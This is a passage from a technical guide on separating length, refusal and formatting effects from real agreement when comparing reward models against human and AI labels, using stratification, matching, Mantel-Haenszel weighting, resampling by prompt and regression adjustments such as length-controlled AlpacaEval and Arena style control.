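The simulation was easier than a real analysis because the researchers knew each labeller's objective. Preference datasets seldom record it, and age, education or nationality are rough substitutes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, and regard randomly assigned prompts as the gold standard. In Community Alignment, only about 2% of conversations started from a prompt supplied by the dataset's researchers. Random assignment would let an analyst compare a reward model's agreement with two groups on the same kinds of prompt. The labels might be less realistic,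 though, since people may judge an answer differently when they had no reason to ask the question.

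## Matching and stratifying the pairs

An analyst can limit the influence of prompts, refusals and length on an agreement rate by comparing only pairs that are alike in those respects. In stratification, the analyst groups pairs by these features and computes a separate rate for each group. In matching, the analyst finds a similar pair in another dataset for each pair in the first, and discards pairs that have no match. Both methods work without a formula for how length affects preference, but they require enough pairs of every kind.

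### Setting up the comparison

The first step is to state which two agreement rates to compare. If both labellers judged the same pairs, no matching is needed, and stratifying the pairs shows where the gap between the rates comes from. If they judged different pairs, the analyst has to make the two sets comparable first.

The analyst then records five features of every pair:

- the length gap, as the logarithm of one response's length divided by the other's
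- the refusal pattern (neither response refuses, one does, or both do)
- the style of each refusal
- the type of prompt, including whether the request is harmful
- the chatbots that wrote the responses

The effects of length and refusal language on ratings can depend on the type of prompt. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares people's ratings of chatbot responses while holding the prompt, the chatbot and the response's position constant. Longer responses got higher ratings, and responses with refusal language got lower ones. In conversations about controversial topics, length had a larger effect and refusal language a smaller one. An analyst who records length and refusals therefore also needs to record the type of prompt.

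It's best to define strata using only the prompt and the responses, not the label. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a reward model's accuracy separately for pairs where the longer response was preferred and pairs where the shorter one was. That works well with a single set of labels, but two labellers can prefer different responses in the same pair, which would put the pair in a different group for each labeller. The reward model's accuracies against the two labellers within a group would then cover different pairs.

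Matched pairs should have the same categories, and their length gaps should differ by no more than a set tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 in the log ratio, for example, allows the length ratios of two matched pairs to differ by about 10%. Using several categories can leave few pairs in each stratum. Three refusal patterns, four prompt types and five length bins make 60 strata, so a dataset of 1,000 pairs has an average of about 17 per stratum. Twenty chatbots can form 190 pairings, so also matching exactly on chatbots is usually impossible. The analyst has to match on the features most likely to affect both labels and scores, and check the others afterwards.

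Stratifying can't separate the effects of length and quality if the longer output is almost always the better one. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares two ways for people to assess quality, the output generated to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. People chose the longer output 66.9% of the time, but almost no pairs could be used to tell whether they were responding to quality or length. A regression can estimate the result at equal length even when few pairs are close in length. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) adjusts win rates this way, but notes that the method assumes the regression has accurately learned how length affects preference.

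### Averaging across strata

Let Aₛ be the agreement rate in stratum s, and wₛ a fixed weight for that stratum, with the weights adding up to 1. Then

standardised agreement = Σ wₛAₛ.

The analyst uses the same weights for both rates, so a difference between the rates can't come from a different mix of strata. The weights can be the strata's shares of the combined data or their expected shares in actual use. This choice can change the overall gap when the gap varies between strata, so the analyst reports the weights with the result.

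In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, the reward model's agreement with the second group of labellers was five points higher than with the first on both chat and safety prompts, but ten points lower overall. Standardised agreement is five points higher with the second group, whatever weights we give the two prompt types.

The Mantel-Haenszel method, a standard tool in epidemiology, uses the data to set the weights. If a stratum contains n₁ₛ pairs from one group and n₂ₛ from the other, then

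Mantel-Haenszel gap = Σ kₛ(A₂ₛ − A₁ₛ) / Σ kₛ, where kₛ = n₁ₛn₂ₛ / (n₁ₛ + n₂ₛ).

A stratum gets a large weight only if both groups have many pairs in it. If each group in the example has 1,000 pairs, the chat stratum has 900 from one group and 400 from the other, so its weight k is 277. The safety stratum has 100 and 600, so its weight is 86. The Mantel-Haenszel gap is again five points.

There is also a version for odds. Let a be the number of pairs in a stratum on which the reward model agrees with the label, d the number on which it disagrees, and Nₛ the total for both groups:

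Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio = Σ (a₂ₛd₁ₛ / Nₛ) / Σ (a₁ₛd₂ₛ / Nₛ).

Here it is 1.35, meaning that the odds of agreement are about a third higher with the second group.

Mantel-Haenszel estimates stay fairly stable with many small strata, which makes them useful after fine matching. But the weights depend on which pairs each group labeled, so estimates from two studies may not be comparable. A stratum with pairs from only one group gets zero weight and drops out of the estimate without warning.

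An average can hide gaps in opposite directions. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested whether reward models score stereotypical sentences higher than sentences that contradict the stereotype. Skywork-8B chose the anti-stereotypical sentence 49% of the time overall, which looks neutral, but the rate was 36% for gender and 57% for race. An analyst should therefore report the rate for each stratum as well as the average.

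### Intervals, balance and dropped pairs

Pairs that share a prompt are not independent. Four responses to one prompt form six pairs, and if a labeller misreads the prompt, all six labels may be wrong. If results for pairs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the agreement rate is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 times what it would be for independent pairs, and the standard error is 1.6 times as large.

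Resampling by prompt takes this into account. The analyst draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs and labels that belong to each one, and recalculates the result. The middle 95% of the results from many such draws gives an interval. For two labellers who judged the same pairs:

```
def gap(pairs):
    total = 0
    for stratum, weight in weights.items():
        group  = [p for p in pairs if p.stratum == stratum]
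        total += weight * mean(p.agrees_ai - p.agrees_human for p in group)
    return total

results = []
for _ in range(10_000):
    drawn  = random.choices(prompts, k=len(prompts))
    sample = [p for prompt in drawn for p in pairs_by_prompt[prompt]]
    results.append(gap(sample))

print(gap(all_pairs), percentile(results, [2.5, 97.5]))
```

The weights stay fixed across draws. If a stratum is so small that some draws include none of its pairs, it needs to be merged with a similar stratum.

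If a few people supplied most of the labels, the analyst should also resample by person. *JudgmentBench* does this for an experiment in which annotators judged the same pairs twice, and it keeps each person's two judgments together. Ghazaryan and Dönmez likewise group comparisons that use the same sentence template when they resample.

After matching, the analyst checks whether the two sets are similar. A useful report gives the average length gap, the length-only baseline, the share of refusal pairs and the mix of prompts and chatbots for each set, before and after matching. It also gives the share of pairs dropped, because the result applies only to the kinds of pairs that remain.

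Filtering preference pairs for a purpose unrelated to length can greatly change how often the shorter response wins. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) tests methods for picking the most useful training examples from a pool of human preference pairs. The shorter response won 40.3% of the pairs in the full pool, but 80.6% of those in the 10% selected by one method, TracIn. A rule that always picks the longer response would therefore agree with about 60% of the labels in the full pool but fewer than 20% in the selection. In a random 10%, the shorter response won 39.9% of the pairs, so the shift came from TracIn, not the smaller sample.

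### Three designs for controlling length

The simplest design keeps only pairs whose two responses are nearly equal in length, so neither the labeller nor the reward model can use length to choose between them. This may discard most of the data and, where length is a mediator, part of what the labeller valued.

A second design balances the labels so that longer and shorter responses win equally often in every bin of length gaps, as Singhal and colleagues did with their training data. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses a simpler version, splitting the training pairs by whether the preferred response is longer and sampling from each side. In a balanced test set, the length-only baseline is 50% in every bin. The reward model can still choose by length, but doing so now lowers its agreement rate.

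The two-judge model from the first section shows how much this matters. Suppose every pair has a length gap of 1, the labeller favours longer responses with λ = 1, and the labeller's values correlate at 0.5 with the reward model's. The last column gives the rates for pairs with no length gap.

| Reward model | All pairs | Balanced pairs | Pairs of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours longer responses (λ = 1) | 80.8% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
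| Ignores length (λ = 0) | 59.6% | 68.0% | 66.7% |

The two reward models match the labeller's values equally well, but the one that gives longer responses higher scores agrees with the labels 21 points more often on all pairs and four points less often on balanced pairs. It does worse on balanced pairs because balancing gives extra weight to pairs in which the shorter response won. This labeller picks a shorter response only when it is clearly better, and a reward model that doesn't use length also scores the shorter response higher in most of those cases.

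Balancing is also awkward when two labellers have judged the same pairs, because a set balanced for the human labels usually isn't balanced for the AI labels. To balance both, the analyst has to discard some of the pairs the labellers disagree on, and those pairs produce the gap between the two agreement rates.

The third design matches pairs across two datasets on the signed length gap, the winner's length relative to the loser's. A pair whose winner is 30% longer is matched with one from the other dataset whose winner is also about 30% longer. This gives both datasets the same length-only baseline. Length still affects both agreement rates, but a difference in how often longer responses win can no longer explain why the rates differ.

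For example, Starling-RM-34B agreed with Chatbot Arena voters on 39% of pairs where the shorter response won and roughly 79% of pairs where the longer one won. If those two rates held everywhere, it would score 63% on a dataset where longer responses win 60% of the time and 59% on one where they win half the time. Matching on the signed gap would remove that four-point difference. However, if one group of labellers has a real preference for detail and the other doesn't, matching removes that difference too, because the winner determines the sign of the gap.

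### Reference answers in five lengths

AlpacaEval measures a chatbot's quality by how often a judge prefers its answers to GPT-4's. GPT-4's answers are fairly long, so a chatbot that writes short answers is at a disadvantage. Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca to correct for this. Its references are the GPT-4 answers described earlier, in five length bands, each 200 words wide. The judge compares the chatbot's answer with the reference from the same band.

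Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to measure how much of the benefit of direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from longer answers. DPO trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO raised the win rates of three sizes of the chatbot Tülu 2 by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against the ordinary references. Against references from the same length band, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, so most of the benefit remained.

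Matching by band also brought the win rates from human and AI judges closer together. With the ordinary references, GPT-4 as a judge gave three styles of GPT-4 answer win rates 3.5 to 5.2 points higher than people did. With the matched references, its win rates were 0.7 to 1.1 points lower than people's, a difference small enough to be sampling error. However, two judges can give an answer style the same overall win rate while disagreeing about many individual pairs.

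Fixed length bands can match answers of nearly equal length with very different references. If a chatbot lengthened an answer from 199 to 201 words, the new reference would typically be more than twice as long as before and have a much higher win rate against GPT-4's ordinary answers. DPO lengthened the largest Tülu 2 model's answers from an average of 184 words to 267, so many of them probably moved up a band. Part of the apparent length effect may come from the stronger references in that band. Matching each answer to a reference within a set tolerance of its own length would avoid the jump, but it would require many more reference answers.

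GPT-4 wrote the references to a word limit, so they may also differ in quality for reasons other than length. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer to a particular length can change its meaning or quality.

### A length-matched control for reward scores

Ghazaryan and Dönmez used matching to check whether length explained a preference in reward models. They gave each reward model a context sentence, such as one introducing a professor, and two possible continuations. One continuation was stereotypical but relevant, and the other was unrelated. Of the five reward models they studied closely, four preferred the stereotypical sentence in 87–95% of pairs. The unrelated sentences were shorter, averaging 6.6 words against 8.4, so the models might have preferred longer text.

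For the control, the researchers replaced each unrelated sentence with an unrelated one from another item, chosen to match the stereotypical sentence in length. At least 98% of the replacements had exactly the same number of words. They also ran a companion regression on the original pairs:

log-odds of preferring a sentence = β₀ + β₁ × (its length − the other's length, in tokens).

At equal length the second term is zero, so β₀ alone determines the preference. The table shows the results converted to the share of pairs in which the reward model preferred the stereotypical sentence.

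| Reward model | Original pairs | Regression, at equal length | Length-matched replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 87% | 87% | 90% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 87% | 86% | 88% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 91% | 91% | 94% |
| InternLM2-7B | 44% | 42% | 42% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 95% | 94% | 96% |

Length explains almost none of the preference, and the two methods have different weaknesses. The regression keeps the original sentences but assumes that each extra token changes the log-odds by the same amount. The matched control avoids that assumption but replaces the unrelated sentences, and the replacements may fit the context even less well than the originals. This could be why four of the models preferred the stereotypical sentence slightly more often in the control.

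The same researchers found a clear length preference on another dataset, where reward models had to pick the more pleasant of two scenarios. Each extra token raised the odds of choosing a scenario by 7–15%. But adjusting for length changed accuracy by less than three points, because the pleasant and unpleasant scenarios were almost equally long on average. A reward model's length preference has little effect on its agreement rate when length doesn't predict the label.

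The sentences in these tests differ by a few words, but two chatbot responses can differ by hundreds, so it would be risky to assume that length matters as little when comparing responses.

### An audit of 1,000 pairs

Suppose people and an AI judge have both labelled the same 1,000 pairs, and an analyst compares a reward model's agreement with each set of labels. The numbers in this example are invented.

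| Stratum | Pairs | Agreement with humans | Agreement with the AI | Gap | Contribution to overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal, near-equal length | 200 | 66% | 67% | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| No refusal, unequal length | 500 | 64% | 72% | 8 points | 4.0 points |
| Refusal pairs | 300 | 40% | 75% | 35 points | 10.5 points |
| **All pairs** | **1,000** | **57.2%** | **71.9%** | **14.7 points** | **14.7 points** |

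Each stratum's contribution to the overall gap is its own gap multiplied by its share of the pairs. Refusal pairs make up 30% of the data but account for 71% of the overall gap.

Splitting the refusal pairs by type of request helps explain the gap. On the 100 pairs with harmful prompts, the reward model agrees with the human labels 70% of the time and with the AI labels 78%. On the 200 with benign prompts, the rates are 25% and 73.5%. Benign refusal pairs therefore account for 9.7 points of the 14.7-point gap, although they are only a fifth of the data.

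Standardising with these strata's own shares would give the same 14.7-point gap, because both labellers judged the same pairs. But if the weights made refusal pairs only 5% of the total and kept the relative sizes of the other two strata, the gap would be 7.5 points.

The contributions don't measure the effects of length or refusal. The 4.0 points from pairs of unequal length include any disagreement the labellers would have had at equal length. If the gap in that stratum had been 1 point, as it was for pairs of near-equal length, the overall gap would have been 3.5 points smaller. Even those 3.5 points might have another cause, since pairs of unequal length may come from different prompts or chatbots.

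Sampling error is a bigger problem than the number of pairs suggests. When both labellers choose the same response, the reward model agrees with both or with neither, so the pair adds nothing to the gap. The gap comes only from pairs that the two labellers mark differently, where the reward model agrees with exactly one of them. If it sides with the AI on b of those pairs and with the humans on c, then across all n pairs in the stratum

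gap = (b − c) / n, with standard error ≈ √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

Suppose the AI and human labellers differ on 60 of the 200 pairs of near-equal length, which is a realistic number. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024), ChatGPT agreed with human labels on 63% of summary comparisons and 72% of helpfulness comparisons, while human annotators agreed with those labels on 69% and 70%. For the reward model's agreement with the AI labels to be one point higher than its agreement with the human labels, it must agree with the AI on 31 of the 60 pairs and with the humans on 29. The standard error of that difference is about 3.9 points, and its 95% interval runs from −7 to +9 points.

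The gap of 1 point is therefore weak evidence that the reward model agrees equally well with both labellers once length is controlled. The true gap could still be 8 points, the same as for pairs of unequal length. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would require about 2,900 pairs of near-equal length, assuming the same rate of disagreement.

The difference between those two strata is uncertain too. If the labellers also differ on 30% of the pairs with unequal lengths, the standard error of the gap for those pairs is 2.4 points. Their gap is then 7 points larger than the gap for pairs of near-equal length, with an interval from −2 to 16. The audit is only weak evidence that length contributes to the gap.

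The result for benign refusal pairs is much firmer. A gap of 48.5 points across 200 pairs means the labellers differed on at least 97 of them, and the standard error can't exceed about 6 points. But because refusals tend to be short, the gap could still come from disagreement about length, wording or whether to refuse.

### When the same model both refuses and answers

Chatbots also refuse some requests far more often than others, and people who make those requests may behave differently whatever the response. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, dealt with this by using the randomness in chatbots' responses. A chatbot given the same prompt twice may refuse once and answer once, so if two users' prompts are nearly identical, chance largely determines which user gets the refusal.

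Kireyev looked for such cases in 354,127 conversations with 15 language models. The outcome was whether the user sent another message after the first response, so it measures continued use, not preference. He described each prompt with a text embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) and a moderation score for how risky it looked. He kept only prompts with some sign of risk and estimated the effect of refusal for the conversations in which the model had refused.

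He used four estimators, which can go wrong in different ways:

- Score matching pairs a refused conversation with an answered one that has a similar moderation score. It needs no statistical model, but it can pair unrelated prompts. One match paired a request for code to "destroy world" with a question about a facial nerve.
- Embedding and score matching also requires the prompts to be similar in meaning, which leaves far fewer pairs.
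- Augmented inverse-propensity weighting (AIPW) uses every conversation, and relies on predictions of how likely a refusal was and how likely the user was to continue.
- Trimmed AIPW drops conversations in which the predicted chance of refusal was below 10% or above 90%.

AIPW starts from two predictions for each conversation: e, the chance that the model would refuse the prompt, and m₀, the chance that the user would continue if the model answered. Let r = Y − m₀, where Y is 1 if the user continued and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of conversations that the model refused. Each conversation contributes

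r / p if the model refused, or −[e / (1 − e)] × r / p if it answered.

The estimated effect is the average over all conversations. The refused conversations show how far users' continued use fell short of the prediction. The answered ones correct errors in the prediction, with more weight on prompts that the model was likely to refuse. In large samples, the estimate is right if the predictions of either refusal or continued use are right. To avoid overfitting, Kireyev made the predictions for each conversation with models trained on other conversations.

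Ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo began with the same request for a hypnosis scene in a cartoon episode. The model refused nine times and answered once. In one of the refused conversations, the user stopped, although the predicted chance of continuing was 29%. With p = 0.163, that conversation contributes −0.293/0.163, or −1.80. The user who got an answer also stopped, although the predicted chance of continuing was 37%. With e = 0.497, that conversation contributes +2.24. This second result suggests that people who make this request tend to stop even when they get an answer, so the refusal accounts for less of the stopping. Across all 36,410 conversations with this model, the average was a drop of 13.4 points in continued use.

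These estimates need overlap, meaning that the model must refuse some prompts of each type and answer others. If it refuses a type of prompt 95% of the time, each answered conversation gets a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19, and a few unusual users can determine the result. Kireyev analysed 19 combinations of model and conversation set, with some models analysed on two sets, and excluded six combinations because they had too few refusals or too imprecise an estimate. One of those excluded was for Llama-2-13b-chat, which refused 68% of its risky prompts. Its estimated effect was −24.5 points with AIPW and −18.0 after trimming.

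Matching can't rule out a hidden confounder, such as a jailbreak phrase that the embedding misses. Rosenbaum's Γ measures how strong a confounder would have to be, as the factor by which it could multiply the odds of refusal for one conversation in a matched pair relative to the other. Suppose exactly one user continued in each of 100 matched pairs, and in 80 of them that user had gotten an answer. If refusal had no effect and there were no hidden confounder, we would expect about 50. With Γ = 3, the expected number could be as high as 75, so 80 would not be surprising. The result stops being significant at the 5% level when Γ reaches about 2.6. In six of the 13 remaining combinations, a hidden feature would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the estimate.

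In seven of the 13, refusal clearly reduced continued use, by 2.9 to 17.4 points. The other six showed no clear effect. Adjusting for the prompt sometimes changed the estimate substantially. Users of Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only 3 points less likely after adjustment. Most of the raw difference came from the kinds of prompt Koala refused.

The GPT-3.5 Turbo results show why it matters to account for repeated users. Refusal appeared to increase continued use by 8.2 points, with an interval of 6.0 to 10.3 if all conversations were independent. But many conversations came from the same people, and grouping them by user widened the interval to −5.9 to 22.2. Continued use also doesn't indicate satisfaction, since across the 13 combinations, 58% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% used jailbreak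 tactics to try to get around the refusal.

The same approach could work for preference labels, although RAW doesn't test it. An analyst could sample one chatbot many times on each prompt and keep the prompts that produce both refusals and answers. For each of these prompts, people and an AI judge would then label refusal pairs (a refusal and an answer) and pairs of two answers. If the gap between the reward model's agreement with people and its agreement with the AI judge were much larger on the refusal pairs, the choice of prompts couldn't explain the difference.

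Length and wording could still explain a difference between refusals and answers, because RAW doesn't separate the act of refusing from how the model refuses. For GPT-4 Turbo, the shorter refusals reduced continued use by 16.6 points and the longer ones by 9.6. The analyst would need to match on length or rewrite the refusals. The method also covers only borderline requests, because a prompt that the chatbot always refuses has no answer to compare with the refusals.

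## Adjusting for length and style by regression

Regression can use every pair, including those that matching would discard. The analyst chooses a formula for how length, refusals and other features affect the label, estimates its coefficients from the data, and predicts what the labels would be if both responses in each pair were alike in those features. But the result depends on the formula, especially for kinds of pairs that are rare in the data.

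### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used regression to estimate what a chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the chatbot's answer is better than the baseline's. The formula for chatbot m, baseline b and instruction x is

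P(m wins) = σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ·tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)·γₓ ).

The three terms inside the brackets are:

- Model effect, θₘ − θ_b: the difference in general strength between the chatbot and the baseline.
- Length effect, φ·tanh(ΔL / s): ΔL is the length of the chatbot's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the effect. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1. A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.76 and a gap of two gives 0.96, so doubling an already large gap changes little.
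- Instruction effect, (ψₘ − ψ_b)·γₓ: γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ values let chatbots differ in how much that difficulty affects them.

When the two answers are equally long, ΔL is zero and the length effect disappears. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with that term set to zero:

win rate = 100 × average over x of σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)·γₓ ).

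The adjusted result still behaves like a win rate because every term in the regression changes sign when the chatbot and the baseline swap places. Their win rates against each other therefore add up to 100%, and the baseline scores 50% against itself.

Claude 3 Opus wrote answers about two-thirds as long as the baseline's. Its win rate was 29.0% before the adjustment and 40.4% after it, a change of about 0.5 in log-odds. The adjustment also makes the score harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise, its raw win rate against its ordinary answers was 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it was 64.3%. After the adjustment, these rates were 41.9% and 51.6%.

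Adjusting AlpacaEval scores for length raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the comparison covers only 38 chatbots and the improvement has a p-value of 0.07. Arena voters also favour longer responses, so the closer match with their rankings doesn't show that the adjustment removed the whole length effect. It suggests that length raised the raw AlpacaEval scores more than it influenced the voters.

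Dubois and colleagues estimate the instruction difficulties once, using all the chatbots, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each chatbot, so adding a new chatbot leaves the existing scores unchanged. Some later users drop the instruction effect. For example, *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses this shorter formula to compare personalised chatbots with GPT-4o.

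### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's ratings come from a Bradley-Terry fit, a logistic regression in which each chatbot has a single coefficient for its strength. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the group behind the site, describes how to add style to the same regression:

P(A wins) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ ).

The four z values compare the two answers' lengths in tokens and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then normalised. For length, the fraction before normalisation equals tanh(½·ln(length A / length B)), so it depends only on the ratio of the lengths.

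Length had the largest style coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time against an equally strong chatbot. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists came from lists tending to appear in longer answers.

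The table shows how some chatbots' overall ranks changed in August 2024.

| Chatbot | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for formatting changed Claude 3 Opus's rank much more than controlling for length did, even though length has the larger coefficient. A chatbot's change in rank depends on both how unusual its style is and how strongly voters react to that style.

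These chatbots are long out of date, but the method is still in use. The site is now called Arena, and its ranking code is open source, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). The code is in PyPI's *Arena-Rank* package, whose examples include the style-controlled leaderboard. Arena has also introduced a control for sentiment and an adjustment for factuality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes style control in its method for a competing leaderboard.

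According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the site launched AutoEvals in July 2026 to rank chatbots with reward models based on millions of user preferences. If those reward models have learned the voters' preference for length, that preference could affect the automatic rankings too.

### Regressing the label on the margin

LMSYS's regression estimates the strength of chatbots. With a small change, it can estimate how well a reward model's margin predicts a label once length and refusals are in the formula. The analyst calls the two responses in each pair A and B at random and records:

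- m, the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, divided by the standard deviation of the margins
- L, the logarithm of A's length divided by B's
- R, which is 1 if only A refuses, −1 if only B refuses, and 0 otherwise.

The simplest regression contains only the margin:

log-odds that the label picks A = β·m.

The adjusted version adds the other features, and lets their effects differ between, say, benign and harmful prompts:

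log-odds that the label picks A = β·m + γ·L + δ·R + H·(β′·m + γ′·L + δ′·R),

where H is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. H doesn't appear by itself because both responses answer the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't favour A. There is no constant term for a similar reason: the order of A and B is random.

In the simple regression, β measures how strongly the margin predicts the label for any reason, including a shared preference for length. The adjusted regression compares pairs with the same length gap and refusal pattern, and the strength of the prediction is β for benign pairs and β + β′ for harmful pairs. If the margin predicts the label only because both reflect length, β falls to zero when length is added to the regression.

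The model of two judges from the first section shows this exactly. Let r again be the correlation between the judges' values, with λ₁ the labeller's preference for length and λ₂ the reward model's. Regressing the labeller's score gap on the margin alone gives a coefficient of (r + λ₁λ₂) / (1 + λ₂²). Adding length changes the margin's coefficient to r and gives length a coefficient of λ₁ − rλ₂. (The margin here keeps its original scale.)

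| r | λ₁ | λ₂ | Agreement | Margin coefficient, alone | Margin coefficient, with length | Length coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 66.7% | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 66.7% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 77.0% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 42.0% | −0.25 | 0.50 | 1.5 |

The top two rows have the same agreement rate and the same coefficient for the margin alone. Adding length to the regression lowers the coefficient to zero for the judges who share only a length preference, but leaves it at 0.50 for the judges who share values. In the bottom row, a reward model that penalizes length appears to disagree with the labeller until length is added to the regression.

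The length coefficient measures only the part of the labeller's length preference that the margin doesn't already account for. The labeller's preference for length is equally strong in the last two rows, but the coefficient is 0.5 in one and 1.5 in the other. To measure the whole preference, the analyst has to leave the margin out of the regression.

### Testing the change on held-out pairs

The analyst observes only the labels, not the labeller's score gap, which makes it harder to compare the margin's coefficient before and after adding length. In logistic or probit regression, adding a feature that helps to predict the label can raise the other features' coefficients even if it is unrelated to those features. Suppose r = 0.5, the labeller favours length (λ₁ = 1) and the reward model ignores it (λ₂ = 0). Adding length then raises the margin's probit coefficient from 0.38 to 0.58, although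 the margin and length are unrelated.

It is safer to measure how much the margin improves predictions for pairs that the regression hasn't seen. All pairs from the same prompt should be on the same side of the split, so that the regression can't benefit from having seen the prompt:

```
def held_out_loss(features):
    losses = []
    for train, test in split_by_prompt(pairs, folds=5):
        model = fit_logistic(train, features, intercept=False)
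        for pair in test:
            p = model.probability(pair, pair.label)
            losses.append(-log(p))
    return mean(losses)

surface = ["L", "R", "H*L", "H*R"]
gain = held_out_loss(surface) - held_out_loss(surface + ["m", "H*m"])
```

The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the regression gave to the response the labeller chose. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693. If the longer response wins 60% of the time and nothing else is known, the best possible loss is 0.673, so length alone lowers the loss by only 0.020. The gain in the last line of the code is how much adding the margin to the surface features lowers the loss. Resampling the prompts, as in the earlier comparison of strata, gives an interval for the gain.

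To compare human and AI labels, the analyst fits the same regression to each set. Coefficient sizes can be misleading here too, because inconsistent labelling shrinks all the coefficients. If people label less consistently than the AI judge, the margin coefficient will be smaller for the human labels even if people and the judge follow the same values. The ratio of the length coefficient to the margin coefficient is less affected, since random inconsistency shrinks both by a similar proportion.

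Errors in measuring refusals can also make the regression overstate the margin's effect. The reward model takes the whole response as input, so its score can reflect a polite refusal that a phrase search missed. If that refusal also affects the labeller's choice, the regression will attribute this effect to the margin.

### Subtracting the expected score at each length

Another approach corrects the reward scores without using any labels. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat each score as the sum of an underlying reward and a bias that depends only on length. They estimate the average score at each length, r̂(length), and subtract the difference between the two averages from the margin:

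calibrated margin = margin − ( r̂(length of y₁) − r̂(length of y₂) ).

They estimate r̂ at a particular length with locally weighted regression, which fits a straight line through the scores of the responses closest to that length, giving more weight to the closer ones. The height of the line at that length is the estimate. The procedure then repeats with less weight on responses whose scores are far from the fit. The estimates across lengths form a smooth curve that can rise steeply among short responses and flatten among long ones.

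The method assumes that the underlying rewards of the two responses are equal on average, whatever their lengths. If longer responses really are better, subtracting the curve also removes some of that difference in quality. Huang and colleagues therefore also offer a setting that subtracts only part of the estimated bias.

Correcting for length raised the mean score of 33 reward models from the August 2024 RewardBench leaderboard by 3.11 points, with individual changes ranging from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 9.2. The paper's chart attributes the 3.11-point gain to locally weighted regression alone, but the text attributes it to a version that first subtracts a fixed length penalty. A crude correction that subtracts only the fixed penalty, 0.001 per character, achieved most of the improvement, with a mean gain of 2.18 points.

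That gain was measured when many reward models strongly favoured longer responses. Of the ten leading models that Huang and colleagues examined, eight showed a serious length bias. The method changes few choices for models with little bias, so the average gain would probably be smaller for recent models.

The same correction can reduce agreement with preference labels. In the two-judge model, removing the length preference from a reward model lowers its agreement with a length-favouring labeller from 77.0% to 61.5%, with no change in values.

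Another weakness is that Huang and colleagues pooled responses from different prompts, fitting each reward model's curve to all 5,970 responses in the four scored sections of RewardBench. The curve can therefore rise with length even when the model penalises longer responses to the same prompt, as Skywork-Llama-8B does on mathematics problems. Subtracting the curve would then increase that penalty. Fitting the curve to differences between responses to the same prompt would avoid this, but it would need several responses to each prompt.

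### A lead that shrinks under length control

In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) show how much length control can change a comparison. They trained the language model Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, using scores from a Skywork reward model, and tested it on Arena-Hard-v2, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a fixed baseline. The benchmark controls for length as Arena's style control does, by adding relative length to the Bradley-Terry fit without changing the responses or the judge's choices.

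| Model | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, length-controlled | Creative writing | Creative writing, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.63 | 15.03 | 16.53 | 18.93 |
| After training | 21.03 | 16.60 | 48.20 | 46.20 |
| Lead | 5.40 | 1.57 | 31.67 | 27.27 |

Length control removes 71% of the trained model's lead on hard prompts but only 14% on creative writing. The remaining 1.57-point lead on hard prompts may not be real, since the trained model's score alone has an interval of ±1.4 points.

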